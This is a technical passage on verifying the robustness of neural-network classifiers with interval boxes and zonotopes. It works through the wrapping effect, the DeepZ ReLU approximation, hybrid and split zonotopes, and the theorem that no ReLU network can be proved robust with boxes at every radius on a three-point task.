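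Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any continuous classifier, the smallest box around the true score differences would decide robustness exactly. Robustness depends only on the lowest value of each margin, which is the lower end of that margin's interval in the box. Enclosing the intermediate layers in boxes loses precision. Mao and colleagues' small ReLU network has a true smallest margin of 0.3 on the square $[-1, 1]^2$, but the layer-by-layer box gives a lower bound of −0.6.

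### Ten rotations

With more layers, the loss can multiply. Take a network in which every layer has two neurons and turns its input by 45 degrees:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each layer also adds constants large enough to keep both neurons on, even at the bottom of their box ranges. The inputs fill a square with half-width $\delta$. Every entry of $|R|$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so each layer multiplies the box's half-width by $\sqrt{2}$.

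After one rotation, the box's ranges are still exact, since a square standing on its corner extends $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$ from its centre. After two, the true square is upright again with half-width $\delta$, but the box's half-width is $2\delta$. After ten, the true square is again upright with half-width $\delta$, but the box's half-width is $(\sqrt{2})^{10}\delta = 32\delta$. If the final margin is 1 plus the first neuron's deviation from its central value, the true radius is 1 and the box proves only 1/32. The zonotope multiplies the ten matrices together, which keeps the square exact, and so proves the full radius of 1.

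Interval analysts call this the wrapping effect. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, credit Moore with first observing it, in 1965. Moore wanted guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations, and the classical example from that work is the system $u_1' = u_2$, $u_2' = -u_1$, whose solutions circle the origin. A square of starting points rotates about the origin without changing size. A method that encloses the rotated square in an upright one at each time step includes points that no true solution reaches, and must then follow those points too. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use 45-degree rotations to illustrate the same effect in neural networks.

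Even a tiny initial uncertainty can grow large. Rump (1999), in *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, repeatedly multiplies a complex number by $(1 + i)/\sqrt{2}$, which rotates it by 45 degrees, with rounding as the only source of error. A hundred steps widen the interval by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$ (Rump puts it at more than $10^{16}$). Double-precision numbers carry about 16 digits, so almost no digits are still certain at the end.

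The box can even grow while the true set shrinks. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the example of a signal filter that computes each value as 1.8 times the previous one minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus an input known to within half a per cent. The computed values settle near 14, but the interval containing them is 117 wide after ten steps and about $10^{33}$ wide after a hundred. Deviations in the real filter shrink by about 5% per step in the long run. The interval widths more than double at each step because subtracting intervals adds their widths, so the widths follow the same recurrence with +0.9 in place of −0.9.

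Wide layers make the growth faster. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) replace the 45-degree turn with random orthogonal maps, which are rotations and reflections in $n$ dimensions. The absolute values of the entries in each row of such a matrix sum to about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, so each layer multiplies the box's half-width by about that number. With 100 neurons per layer the factor is about 8, and ten layers give a factor of about a billion. The true factor stays near 8 at any depth, because a sequence of orthogonal maps is also an orthogonal map. Mao and colleagues likewise find that, in linear networks with random initial weights, tightness falls exponentially with depth.

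These growth rates are for layers without ReLUs. They don't carry over directly to trained classifiers, because trained weights are not random and ReLUs cut off the negative part of each range. But Mirman and colleagues warn that in networks as deep as ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, the imprecision can still grow until the numbers overflow.

### Dependence, wrapping and some older remedies

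Interval analysts disagree about how to classify this loss. Neher and colleagues distinguish wrapping from the dependency problem, which is the failure to recognise that two occurrences are the same variable. The dependency problem is what made $x - x$ too wide earlier. They illustrate wrapping with a square turned by 45 degrees. The upright box around it has twice its area, and they say that this excess does not come from dependency. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, treats wrapping as the form of dependence that comes from long chains of operations. He treats cancellation as another form, in which widths add up although the quantities largely cancel.

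Neumaier's account fits networks better. In the two-layer example, the box can be described as enclosing a diamond in a square or as treating the two occurrences of $x_2$ as separate variables. Both descriptions lead to the same false counterexample. The verifier loses the connection between the neurons when it draws the box after the first layer, and the bound on the margin becomes too wide when the second layer adds the neurons.

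Interval analysis also has remedies, such as Rudolf Lohner's method, which rotates the box's axes as the computation proceeds so that the box stays roughly aligned with the set inside it. Krukowski and colleagues adapted a related technique to networks and compared it with affine arithmetic, the calculation behind zonotopes. The two methods gave bounds of similar size, but affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster on large networks.

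Revol's comparison also includes a remedy that multiplies several steps into one matrix before applying it to the intervals, so that opposite signs cancel before the method takes absolute values. This would also fix the box bound in the two-layer example. For $\delta$ below 1.5, a verifier can tell from the ranges of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that both ReLUs are on, so it could replace the whole network with $2x_1 + 3$ and bound that directly. But it can't multiply the matrices across an unstable neuron, because the ReLU there is not a single affine function.

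### Subtracting the scores before bounding them

No ReLU follows the last affine layer, so a verifier can always merge the subtraction of the scores into that layer. Suppose a hidden neuron $h$ lies in [1, 3], the correct class's score is $h + 0.5$ and the rival's is $h$. Bounding the scores separately gives the ranges [1.5, 3.5] and [1, 3], so the lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. Merging cancels $h$ and gives a margin of exactly 0.5.

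Let a hidden neuron with half-width $\rho$ have weight $a$ in the correct score and $b$ in the rival score. With separate ranges, the neuron lowers the bound on the margin by $(|a| + |b|)\rho$, and with merged formulas by $|a - b|\rho$. Merging therefore raises the bound by $2\rho$ times the smaller of $|a|$ and $|b|$ if the weights have the same sign, and makes no difference otherwise. Here $a$, $b$ and $\rho$ are all 1, so merging raises the bound by 2, from −1.5 to 0.5.

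Gowal and colleagues call this step eliding the last layer and list it among their improvements to training with boxes. A year later, Morawiecki and colleagues still describe the check with separate score ranges. More recent papers on certified training, such as *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), merge the last layer with the score differences before computing any box bounds.

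Merging does not repair the two-layer example, because its margin, $h_1 + h_2 - 3$, is already a merged formula. The harmful cancellation is between the two hidden neurons, one layer further back. To see both losses in one network, let the correct class score $2h_1 + h_2$ and the rival $h_1 + 3$. The difference is still $h_1 + h_2 - 3$, so the true radius is still 1.5. There are now four ways to bound the margin:

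| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Radius it can prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box, separate score ranges | $3 - 8\delta$ | 0.375 |
| Zonotope, separate score ranges | $3 - 6\delta$ | 0.5 |
| Box, scores subtracted first | $3 - 4\delta$ | 0.75 |
| Zonotope, scores subtracted first | $3 - 2\delta$ | 1.5 |

The second row shows that a proof using zonotopes can also fail at the last step. The formulas for the scores are $9 + 3\delta\varepsilon_1 + \delta\varepsilon_2$ and $6 + \delta\varepsilon_1 + \delta\varepsilon_2$. If the verifier reduces these to the ranges $9 \pm 4\delta$ and $6 \pm 2\delta$ before comparing them, it discards the shared symbols before they can cancel. The result is worse than with a box and merged scores, even though the verifier used a zonotope in every layer.

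## Neurons that may be on or off: where the box succeeds and the zonotope fails

In the two-layer classifier and the ten rotations, added constants kept every hidden neuron on, so the zonotopes needed no approximation. A trained network usually has many neurons that are on for some of the allowed inputs and off for others. The usual way of passing a zonotope through such a neuron loses precision, sometimes more than the box does.

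### The DeepZ rule

Let $x$ be the input of an unstable neuron, with computed range $[l, u]$ where $l < 0 < u$, and let $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The graph of $y$ against $x$ runs flat from $(l, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and then rises in a straight line to $(u, u)$.

The verifier already has an affine form for $x$. It needs one for $y$, preferably one that still depends on the same noise symbols. So it writes $y$ as $\lambda x$ plus a remainder, for some slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and bounds the remainder $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \lambda x$. This is zero at the bend and rises on both sides of it, to $-\lambda l$ at the left end and $(1-\lambda)u$ at the right end. Therefore

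$$0 \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \lambda x \;\le\; h, \qquad h = \max\big(-\lambda l,\ (1-\lambda)u\big).$$

In the plot, these bounds enclose the graph in a parallelogram with vertical sides at $l$ and $u$ and two sides of slope $\lambda$, a vertical distance $h$ apart. The lower sloping side passes through the bend.

Singh and colleagues choose the slope that makes the area of the parallelogram, $h(u-l)$, as small as possible. A steeper slope increases $-\lambda l$ and decreases $(1-\lambda)u$, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. That happens at

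$$\lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad h = \frac{-ul}{u-l}.$$

The upper side is then the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. (Slopes below 0 or above 1 give larger parallelograms.) The remainder lies between 0 and $h$, so its centre is $\mu = h/2$ and it can deviate from that by $\mu$ either way. One new noise symbol represents the deviation:

$$y = \lambda x + \mu + \mu\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}.$$

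The verifier multiplies every coefficient of $x$ by $\lambda$, adds $\mu$ to the centre and appends one coefficient. This takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols. DeepZ also replaces $\lambda$ and $\mu$ with tiny intervals to allow for rounding.

DeepZ's parallelogram has an area of $-ul$, twice that of the triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$, which is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU graph. Parallelograms with slopes of 0 and 1 have areas of $u(u-l)$ and $-l(u-l)$. For a range of [−1, 1], both of these areas are 2, while the area of DeepZ's parallelogram is 1.

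The parallelogram with the smallest area is not guaranteed to give the best bound on a margin. Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope, but rejected this because it would take too much computation. It also could not be done one neuron at a time. The area rule can be applied to each neuron separately, and it extends to other activation functions. Ayers, Eiras and colleagues (2020), in *PaRoT*, give a version for any convex or concave function, in which one side of the parallelogram joins the ends of the curve and the opposite side touches it. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, from June 2026, still uses a rule of this kind to pass zonotopes through ReLUs.

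### A margin that only the box proves

The lowest point of the parallelogram is $(l, \lambda l)$, and the highest is $(u, u)$. DeepZ therefore gives the neuron's output the range $[\lambda l,\ u]$, while the box gives $[0, u]$. DeepZ's lower bound is negative, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

That is enough to reverse the usual order. Take one input $x$ in [−1, 1] and the margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.25$. Here $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.25$, so DeepZ represents the neuron by

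$$0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}},$$

which ranges over [−0.5, 1]. Its lower bound on the margin is −0.25, and the proof fails. The box gives a lower bound of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, which is exact, so the proof succeeds. Verification with DeepZ is therefore not always at least as precise as verification with boxes.

The negative values that the zonotope wrongly allows can be large. If a neuron's input ranges over [−9, 1], the slope is 0.1 and the zonotope's output range is [−0.9, 1], nearly twice as wide as the true range of [0, 1]. As $l$ falls further, with $u$ fixed at 1, the lower end approaches −1. The zonotope's range is therefore least accurate, relative to the true range, for neurons that are off for most of their input range.

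More often, each method is better at one end of the range. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and the hidden neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The weights are those of the earlier two-layer classifier, but without its constants both neurons are unstable. The true range of their sum is [0, 2]. DeepZ gives [−1, 3] and the box gives [0, 4]. DeepZ has the better upper bound because part of the dependence on $x_2$ still cancels, while the box has the better lower bound because it keeps each ReLU's output at or above zero.

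A box is a zonotope, so zonotopes can avoid this loss. DeepZ uses a wider output range to keep part of the connection between $y$ and $x$. But for the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, Singh and colleagues considered only parallelograms whose output range matches the box's, and took the smallest. Applying the same condition to ReLU would force a slope of 0.

### Two remedies and their limits

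The simplest remedy is to compute both shapes and use the higher of their lower bounds on the margin, which is valid because both shapes are sound. Computing the box adds little to the running time.

Intersecting the box and zonotope ranges at every neuron can give tighter bounds than comparing only the final ones. In Jovanović and colleagues' network, DeepZ's range of [−1, 3] and the box's range of [0, 4] intersect in [0, 3], which is tighter than either. If the sum then enters another ReLU, DeepZ alone would treat that neuron as unstable and approximate it with a slope of 0.75 and another noise symbol. The box's lower bound of 0 shows that the neuron is always on, so the verifier can leave the affine form unchanged. If a neuron is still unstable after the intersection, its shorter range makes the parallelogram smaller. The verifier must store the range [0, 3] next to the affine form, because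 the form alone still allows values down to −1.

Another remedy is to use a slope of 0 at every unstable neuron. The parallelogram becomes a rectangle and the output is

$$y = \frac{u}{2} + \frac{u}{2}\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}},$$

with the box's range, $[0, u]$, and no connection to $x$. At stable neurons the affine form passes through unchanged, as before. Jovanović and colleagues call this method hBox. It is a case of the hybrid zonotope from Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*. A hybrid zonotope gives each neuron an independent term as well as the shared symbols:

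$$x_i = c_i + b_i\eta_i + g_{i1}\varepsilon_1 + \dots + g_{im}\varepsilon_m .$$

Each $\eta_i$ lies between −1 and 1 and appears only in the formula for neuron $i$. This form reduces to a box if there are no shared symbols, and to a plain zonotope if every $b_i$ is zero. An affine layer multiplies the shared coefficients by $W$ and, as in the box rule, the independent radii by $|W|$.

With slope 0, the computed range of every neuron lies inside the range that the box gives it. The proof, which Jovanović and colleagues sketch, goes through the network layer by layer:

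- The input ranges are equal.
- In an affine layer, shared symbols can cancel and so reduce the width, but nothing can make the result wider than the box rule does.
- A neuron that is off outputs 0, which is inside the box's range.
- A neuron that is on keeps its range $[l, u]$, and the box's range after the ReLU contains this.
- An unstable neuron gets $[0, u]$, and the box gives it the same lower bound and an upper bound at least as high.

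The argument fails for DeepZ at the last step because $[\lambda l, u]$ is not inside $[0, u]$. If every hidden neuron is unstable, hBox gives the same bounds as the box, although Jovanović and colleagues describe hBox as strictly tighter.

The box loses the connection to the inputs, and another of their examples shows how much this can loosen the bounds. Two hidden neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$, with $x$ in [−1, 1], and the output is their difference, which is always 0. At $w = 1$ both neurons are always on, so the shared symbol cancels and hBox gives exactly 0. At $w = 0.99$ they are off for a tiny part of the input range, and hBox's lower bound drops to −1.99. DeepZ keeps almost all of the correlation, and its lower bound is about −0.01.

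Some margins defeat both remedies. On the same input range, consider $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/4 + 0.1$, whose true minimum is 0.1. (The last layer of a ReLU network can obtain $x$ from a second hidden neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$, which is on for the whole range.) The box adds the separate minimums and gets 0 − 0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15. DeepZ gets $0.25x + 0.35 + 0.25\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$, which has the same lower bound, so combining the two gains nothing. These are the lower bounds for the three margins on a single input:

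| Margin, for $x$ in [−1, 1] | True minimum | Box | DeepZ | Slope 0 (hBox) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.25$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.99) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.99)$ | 0 | −1.99 | −0.01 | −1.99 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/4 + 0.1$ | 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

A slope of 0.25 would give an exact lower bound on the last margin, because the lower side of the parallelogram would then be $y = x/4$, which cancels the subtracted term. The best slope therefore depends on how later layers use the neuron's output, but DeepZ chooses the slope before analyzing those layers.

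### DeepZ on the AI2 example

Choosing a better slope is not always possible either. In the four-point example from the AI2 paper, the unstable neuron receives $y_1 = 0.5\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 - 0.5\varepsilon_3$, with range [−2, 2]. DeepZ therefore uses $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.5$, and its output is

$$0.25\varepsilon_1 + 0.5\varepsilon_2 - 0.25\varepsilon_3 + 0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_4 .$$

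The other score is still $y_2 = 2 + 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.5\varepsilon_3$, so the margin of class 2 is

$$y_2 - y_1 = 1.5 + 0.25\varepsilon_1 - 0.5\varepsilon_2 + 0.75\varepsilon_3 - 0.5\varepsilon_4 .$$

The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2, so the lower bound is −0.5. AI2's rule, which splits the zonotope at $y_1 = 0$ and joins the results, gives a lower bound of 0 and proves $y_2 \ge y_1$.

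For a general slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the lower bound is $\lambda - 1$ up to $\lambda = 0.5$ and $1 - 3\lambda$ after that. Its maximum is −0.5, at $\lambda = 0.5$, which is the slope DeepZ uses. The bound is lowest at the point where both coordinates equal 1 before the ReLU, which one of the four real inputs produces. The ReLU leaves $y_1$ at 1 there, but the upper side of the parallelogram, which runs from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), allows 1.5. Any convex region that contains the graph of ReLU over [−2, 2] must also contain this segment, so no rule that encloses the neuron's graph in one convex region without using $y_2$ can improve on −0.5.

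AI2's split escapes this limit because the ReLU is affine on each part, where the verifier can compare the two scores directly. (Like the split, DeepZ cannot prove that $y_1 \ge 0$ after the ReLU. Its lower bound is −1.)

### Keeping several zonotopes

Joining the two parts again can waste what the split gained. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the hidden neurons

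$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 3x_2 + 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_2 + 1).$$

Subtracting the scores gives the correct class a margin of $4.2 - 2h_1 - 0.1h_2$. The true minimum is 0.1, at the input (1, 0). The box has $h_1$ in [0, 2] and $h_2$ in [1, 4], and combining the two maximums gives a lower bound of −0.2. No input reaches both maximums, because $h_1$ is largest when $x_2 = 0$, where $h_2$ is smallest.

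The single-zonotope analysis in the paper uses AI2's split-and-join rule at the unstable neuron $h_1$. The joined zonotope contains a point at which both classes score 1.2, so the proof fails. The proof succeeds if the verifier keeps the two parts separate. The margin is $4.2 - 0.1h_2$, which is at least 3.8, where $h_1$ is off, and the affine forms give a margin of at least 0.1 where it is on.

Anderson and colleagues present this as a property that boxes and plain zonotopes cannot prove but a set of two zonotopes can. That is true of the split-and-join rule they use. DeepZ, however, proves it with a single zonotope. The input of $h_1$ ranges over [−2, 2], so $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are again 0.5, and the margin becomes

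$$2.95 - 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 1.35\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_{\text{new}},$$

whose lower bound is exactly 0.1. So split-and-join succeeds and DeepZ fails on the AI2 example, and here it's the other way round. "The zonotope fails" is always a statement about a particular rule for ReLU.

For $x$ in [−1, 1], the box and DeepZ both fail to prove that the margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/4 + 0.1$ is positive, but two zonotopes, one for each half of the interval, succeed. The margin is $-x/4 + 0.1$ on [−1, 0] and $3x/4 + 0.1$ on [0, 1]. Both expressions are affine, so each zonotope gives the exact minimum, 0.1.

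Keeping every part separate soon becomes impossible, since each unstable neuron can double the number of zonotopes. Twenty such neurons could produce about a million. AI2 therefore lets the user limit the number of zonotopes. When there are too many, the program repeatedly replaces two of them with their join until the number is within the limit. Gehr and colleagues pick the pair whose bounding boxes have the closest centres, hoping that joining neighbours adds few surplus points. They describe this as a heuristic, and it may not choose the best pair.

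Anderson and colleagues' own verifier, Charon, also splits the inputs. It first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it chooses between boxes and zonotopes and decides how many to allow in a set. If the proof still fails, it cuts the input region in two and starts again on each half. A policy learned from earlier verification problems makes these choices. Splitting the inputs often makes neurons stable, but the box may need more cuts than the zonotope. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/4 + 0.1$, the zonotope proof succeeds after one cut at $x = 0$. The box still fails on [0, 1], where its lower bound is again 0 − 0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15, because it does not record that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x$ there.

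*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes sets that represent all the combinations at once. Some of their variables may take only two values, so one formula represents a union of exponentially many zonotopes with extra constraints. These sets represent a ReLU network exactly, but extracting an answer requires solving mixed-integer linear programs, which are hard optimisation problems, and the method so far works only on small networks. The sets are also called hybrid zonotopes, but they are unrelated to the independent terms $b_i\eta_i$ above.

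### More layers, more noise symbols

DeepZ adds one noise symbol for every unstable neuron, and every later layer has to process it. In a network with $L$ layers of $p$ neurons, the $k$-th layer may have to process about $kp$ symbols, not counting those from the input. Multiplying their coefficients by a $p \times p$ weight matrix takes about $kp^3$ multiplications. The total over all layers grows as $L^2p^3$, compared with $Lp^2$ for the box. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021) give the same growth rates in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*. For ten layers of 100 neurons, the zonotope could need a few hundred times as many multiplications as the box. A larger perturbation radius also makes more neurons unstable, and Singh and colleagues observed that DeepZ's running time rose with the radius for this reason.

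A verifier can avoid the growth in symbols by giving up some correlations. Ayers and colleagues put the new uncertainty into the neuron's independent term instead of a new symbol, so the number of shared symbols never increases. That uncertainty passes through the next affine layer as it would in a box analysis. Müller and colleagues designed the CH-Zonotope, a variant whose size stays constant, for networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until the values settle. In these networks, the symbols would otherwise accumulate without limit.

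The approximation errors grow too, because an error at one neuron widens the ranges of later neurons, and wider ranges make larger parallelograms. Wider ranges can also make a neuron that is always on look unstable, as happened with the sum in Jovanović and colleagues' network.

A counterpart to the ten rotations shows how far this can go. Let each layer have the two neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and let the next $x$ be 0.8 times their difference. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$, each layer simply multiplies $x$ by 0.8. If $x$ ranges over $[-r, r]$, the box gives both neurons the range $[0, r]$ and their difference the range $[-r, r]$, which is exact. DeepZ uses

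$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \frac{x}{2} + \frac{r}{4} + \frac{r}{4}\varepsilon', \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = -\frac{x}{2} + \frac{r}{4} + \frac{r}{4}\varepsilon'',$$

and the difference is $x + \frac{r}{4}(\varepsilon' - \varepsilon'')$, with range $[-1.5r,\ 1.5r]$. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a half-width of $1.2r$. So the true range shrinks by a fifth in every layer, and DeepZ's range grows by a fifth.

After ten layers, the true half-width is about 0.11 times the original, and DeepZ's is about 6.2 times. If the margin is 1 plus the final $x$, the true radius is about 9.3. The box proves robustness up to that radius, while DeepZ proves it only up to about 0.16. DeepZ's loss comes from the dependency problem, which now occurs inside the zonotope. The remainders $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + x/2$ both equal $|x|/2$ and would cancel, but DeepZ gives each its own noise symbol. Either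 intersecting with box ranges at every layer or using slope 0 restores the exact range here.

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, measured how zonotope errors grow in trained networks. Their networks predict numerical values rather than classes and combine ReLU with other activation functions. For networks trained to reproduce a wavy curve, the zonotope's output range was wider than the range they found by sampling, on average by a factor of 1.08 for two layers, 1.16 for four and 1.44 for eight.

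The errors became far larger when a network's output was fed back into it. The networks were trained to predict the water levels in two connected tanks one time step ahead, and the zonotope from each step was used as the input to the next. With three layers, the zonotope was 1.3 times as large as the sampled set at the start and 4.3 times as large after 33 steps. With eight layers, its median size passed a million after eleven steps and reached about $3 \times 10^{37}$ after thirty, while the sampled set shrank by a factor of more than 10,000. Of 60 runs with eight layers, 41 exceeded a size of 1,000 and 19 stayed below 10.

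These measurements concern models of dynamical systems. Running an eight-layer network thirty times amounts to 240 layers, but an image classifier processes its input only once, so the measurements do not predict how a zonotope behaves on a classifier of ordinary depth.

Fingerhut and colleagues had limited the number of noise symbols in the zonotope after every step, so they also checked whether discarding symbols caused the explosion. They repeated the runs on the tanks and on a pendulum with limits up to ten times higher. The zonotopes after twenty steps became about ten times smaller, but the median step at which they exceeded 100 times the size of the sampled set did not change.

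## Three points on a line: a task no ReLU network can pass with boxes

Rewriting the network removes some of the box's failures, as with the two-layer classifier whose margin simplifies to $2x_1 + 3$. But some robust classifiers have no equivalent network that boxes can prove robust. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved this in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, using only three points on a line.

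The points −2, 0 and 2 have the labels −, + and −. The network maps a number $x$ to a score $f(x)$ and predicts the sign of the score. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so for any perturbation radius $r$ below 1 the three intervals of allowed inputs don't touch, and a classifier can be robust at all three points. The function $1 - |x|$ is one such classifier, because it is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside.

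According to the theorem, every ReLU network, whatever its depth, width or arrangement of layers, has some radius below 1 at which boxes fail to prove this robustness. The proof may still succeed at a radius of 0.9 or 0.99.

### Why every network fails at some radius

Suppose a network passed at every radius below 1. Its score would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside. A ReLU network is continuous, so the score would be 0 at −1 and 1.

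Mirman, Baader and Vechev prove that if a ReLU network gives the value $v$ at two different inputs, then the box analysis of some strictly smaller interval between them has $v$ in its output range. Here two inputs share the output 0, so there is an interval $[a, b]$, with $-1 < a \le b < 1$, whose computed range contains 0. Let $r$ be the larger of $|a|$ and $|b|$. The interval $[-r, r]$ contains $[a, b]$, and enlarging the input box never removes anything from the output box, so the computed range on $[-r, r]$ also contains 0. The lower bound at that radius is therefore not positive, and the proof fails although $r$ is below 1.

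The proof of the general statement breaks the network into elementary steps (copying a value, multiplying by a constant, applying a ReLU, adding two values) and works through them by induction. Addition is the interesting case. Suppose two neurons have the values $(p_1, q_1)$ at one input and $(p_2, q_2)$ at the other, and that the two pairs differ but have the same sum. The midpoint of the two pairs then has this sum too, and it lies strictly inside the smallest box around them. Shrink the input interval slightly at both ends. The neurons' values at the ends change only slightly, so the box around them still contains the midpoint, and the sum of its coordinates is still $v$. (If a neuron has the same value at both inputs, the induction has already dealt with it at an earlier step.)

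The argument applies only to activation functions that never decrease. A neuron with $|x|$ as its activation function would send $[-r, r]$ to $[0, r]$, and boxes could then prove the whole task. But in preliminary experiments, Mirman, Baader and Vechev found that activation functions like $|x|$ made neither training nor proving easier.

### The calculation for the simplest network

The simplest ReLU network for the task is

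$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which equals $1 - |x|$. On $[-r, r]$ its true minimum is $1 - r$. The box gives each neuron the range $[0, r]$ and subtracts both maximums, so its lower bound is $1 - 2r$. This is positive only for $r$ below 0.5.

The two neurons have the values (0, 1) at $x = -1$ and (1, 0) at $x = 1$, and the score is 0 at both inputs. The midpoint from the proof is (0.5, 0.5), which also gives a score of 0. No input produces this point, because at least one of the two neurons is always off, but the box $[0, r] \times [0, r]$ contains it when $r \ge 0.5$.

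Both neurons are unstable, and the zonotope method DeepZ gives them the same formulas as in the earlier network that multiplied $x$ by 0.8 in every layer. This network adds the two neurons instead of subtracting one from the other, so the terms $x/2$ and $-x/2$ cancel. The sum is $\frac{r}{2} + \frac{r}{4}(\varepsilon' + \varepsilon'')$, which ranges over $[0, r]$, so the lower bound on the score is $1 - r$, the true minimum.

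| Radius $r$ | True minimum around 0 | DeepZ | Box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

Both shapes handle the outer points easily. For $r$ below 1, the input interval around 2, $[2 - r, 2 + r]$, is entirely positive, so the first neuron is on, the second is off, and the score is $1 - x$. Its exact range is $[-1 - r, -1 + r]$, which is entirely negative. The calculation around −2 is the mirror image.

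So DeepZ proves this network robust at every radius below 1, which boxes cannot do for any ReLU network. But the theorem only covers a single pass with one box. If the verifier splits $[-r, r]$ at 0, each half has only one active neuron, and the box bound also becomes $1 - r$.

### The absolute value on an uneven interval

DeepZ's result is exact partly because the interval happens to be centred on 0. On an interval that isn't, DeepZ still gets the upper bound on $|x|$ right but not the lower one. The proof needs only the upper bound, because the score $1 - |x|$ is lowest where $|x|$ is highest.

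Take $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ in [−1, 2]. The slope is 2/3 for the first neuron and 1/3 for the second, and $\mu$ is 1/3 for both:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \frac{2x}{3} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\varepsilon', \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = -\frac{x}{3} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\varepsilon''.$$

This time the terms in $x$ don't cancel completely. With $x = 0.5 + 1.5\varepsilon_1$, the sum is

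$$\frac{5}{6} + \frac{1}{2}\varepsilon_1 + \frac{1}{3}\varepsilon' + \frac{1}{3}\varepsilon'',$$

which ranges over [−1/3, 2]. The true range is [0, 2], and the box gives [0, 3]. DeepZ would therefore fail to prove that $|x| + 0.1$ is positive, which the box proves, and the box would fail on $2.1 - |x|$, which DeepZ proves.

The upper bound is exact because the upper sides of the two parallelograms add up to the line joining the ends of the graph of $|x|$, which has the same maximum as the graph. The lower bound is too low because the lower sides add up to $y = x/3$, which is negative for $x < 0$. On a symmetric interval the lower sides add up to $y = 0$, so the lower bound is exact too.

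Adding more ReLUs improves DeepZ's lower bound only a little. Since $|x|$ is never negative, applying another ReLU to it doesn't change the network's output, but each one raises the bound, from −1/3 to −2/7, then −1/4, then −2/9. The bound never reaches 0 this way. Intersecting DeepZ's range with the box range raises it to 0 immediately.

### How close to 1 a box can get

Mirman, Baader and Vechev also prove a stricter limit for networks with only one hidden layer. The points are at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the score must be exactly 1 or −1 at each point. No network with one hidden layer can be box-provable at radius $r$ on $\lceil 2/r \rceil + 5$ or more of these points, where $\lceil\ \rceil$ means rounding up. At a radius of 0.5, this rules out nine or more points, even though the intervals around them are one unit apart.

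To follow a zigzag through the nine points, the score must alternately rise and fall by 2, so its slope alternates between 1 and −1. One natural network starts with a neuron of slope 1 and adds a neuron of weight −2 or 2 at each of the seven turns. Each neuron, once on, stays on at every point further right. At the last point the signed slopes add up to −1, but their absolute values add up to 15, so the box there extends 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 on either side of the score of −1. Starting in the middle, with half the neurons active to the left instead of the right, roughly halves the sum of absolute values, but that sum still grows with the number of points.

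The theorem shows that no arrangement avoids this. With enough points, the absolute slopes of the active neurons add up to more than $2/r$ at one end of the row. Each active neuron adds at least $r/2$ times its absolute slope to the half-width of the computed range, so the half-width exceeds 1. A further estimate shows that the centre of the range is less than this half-width away from 0, so the range contains both positive and negative numbers.

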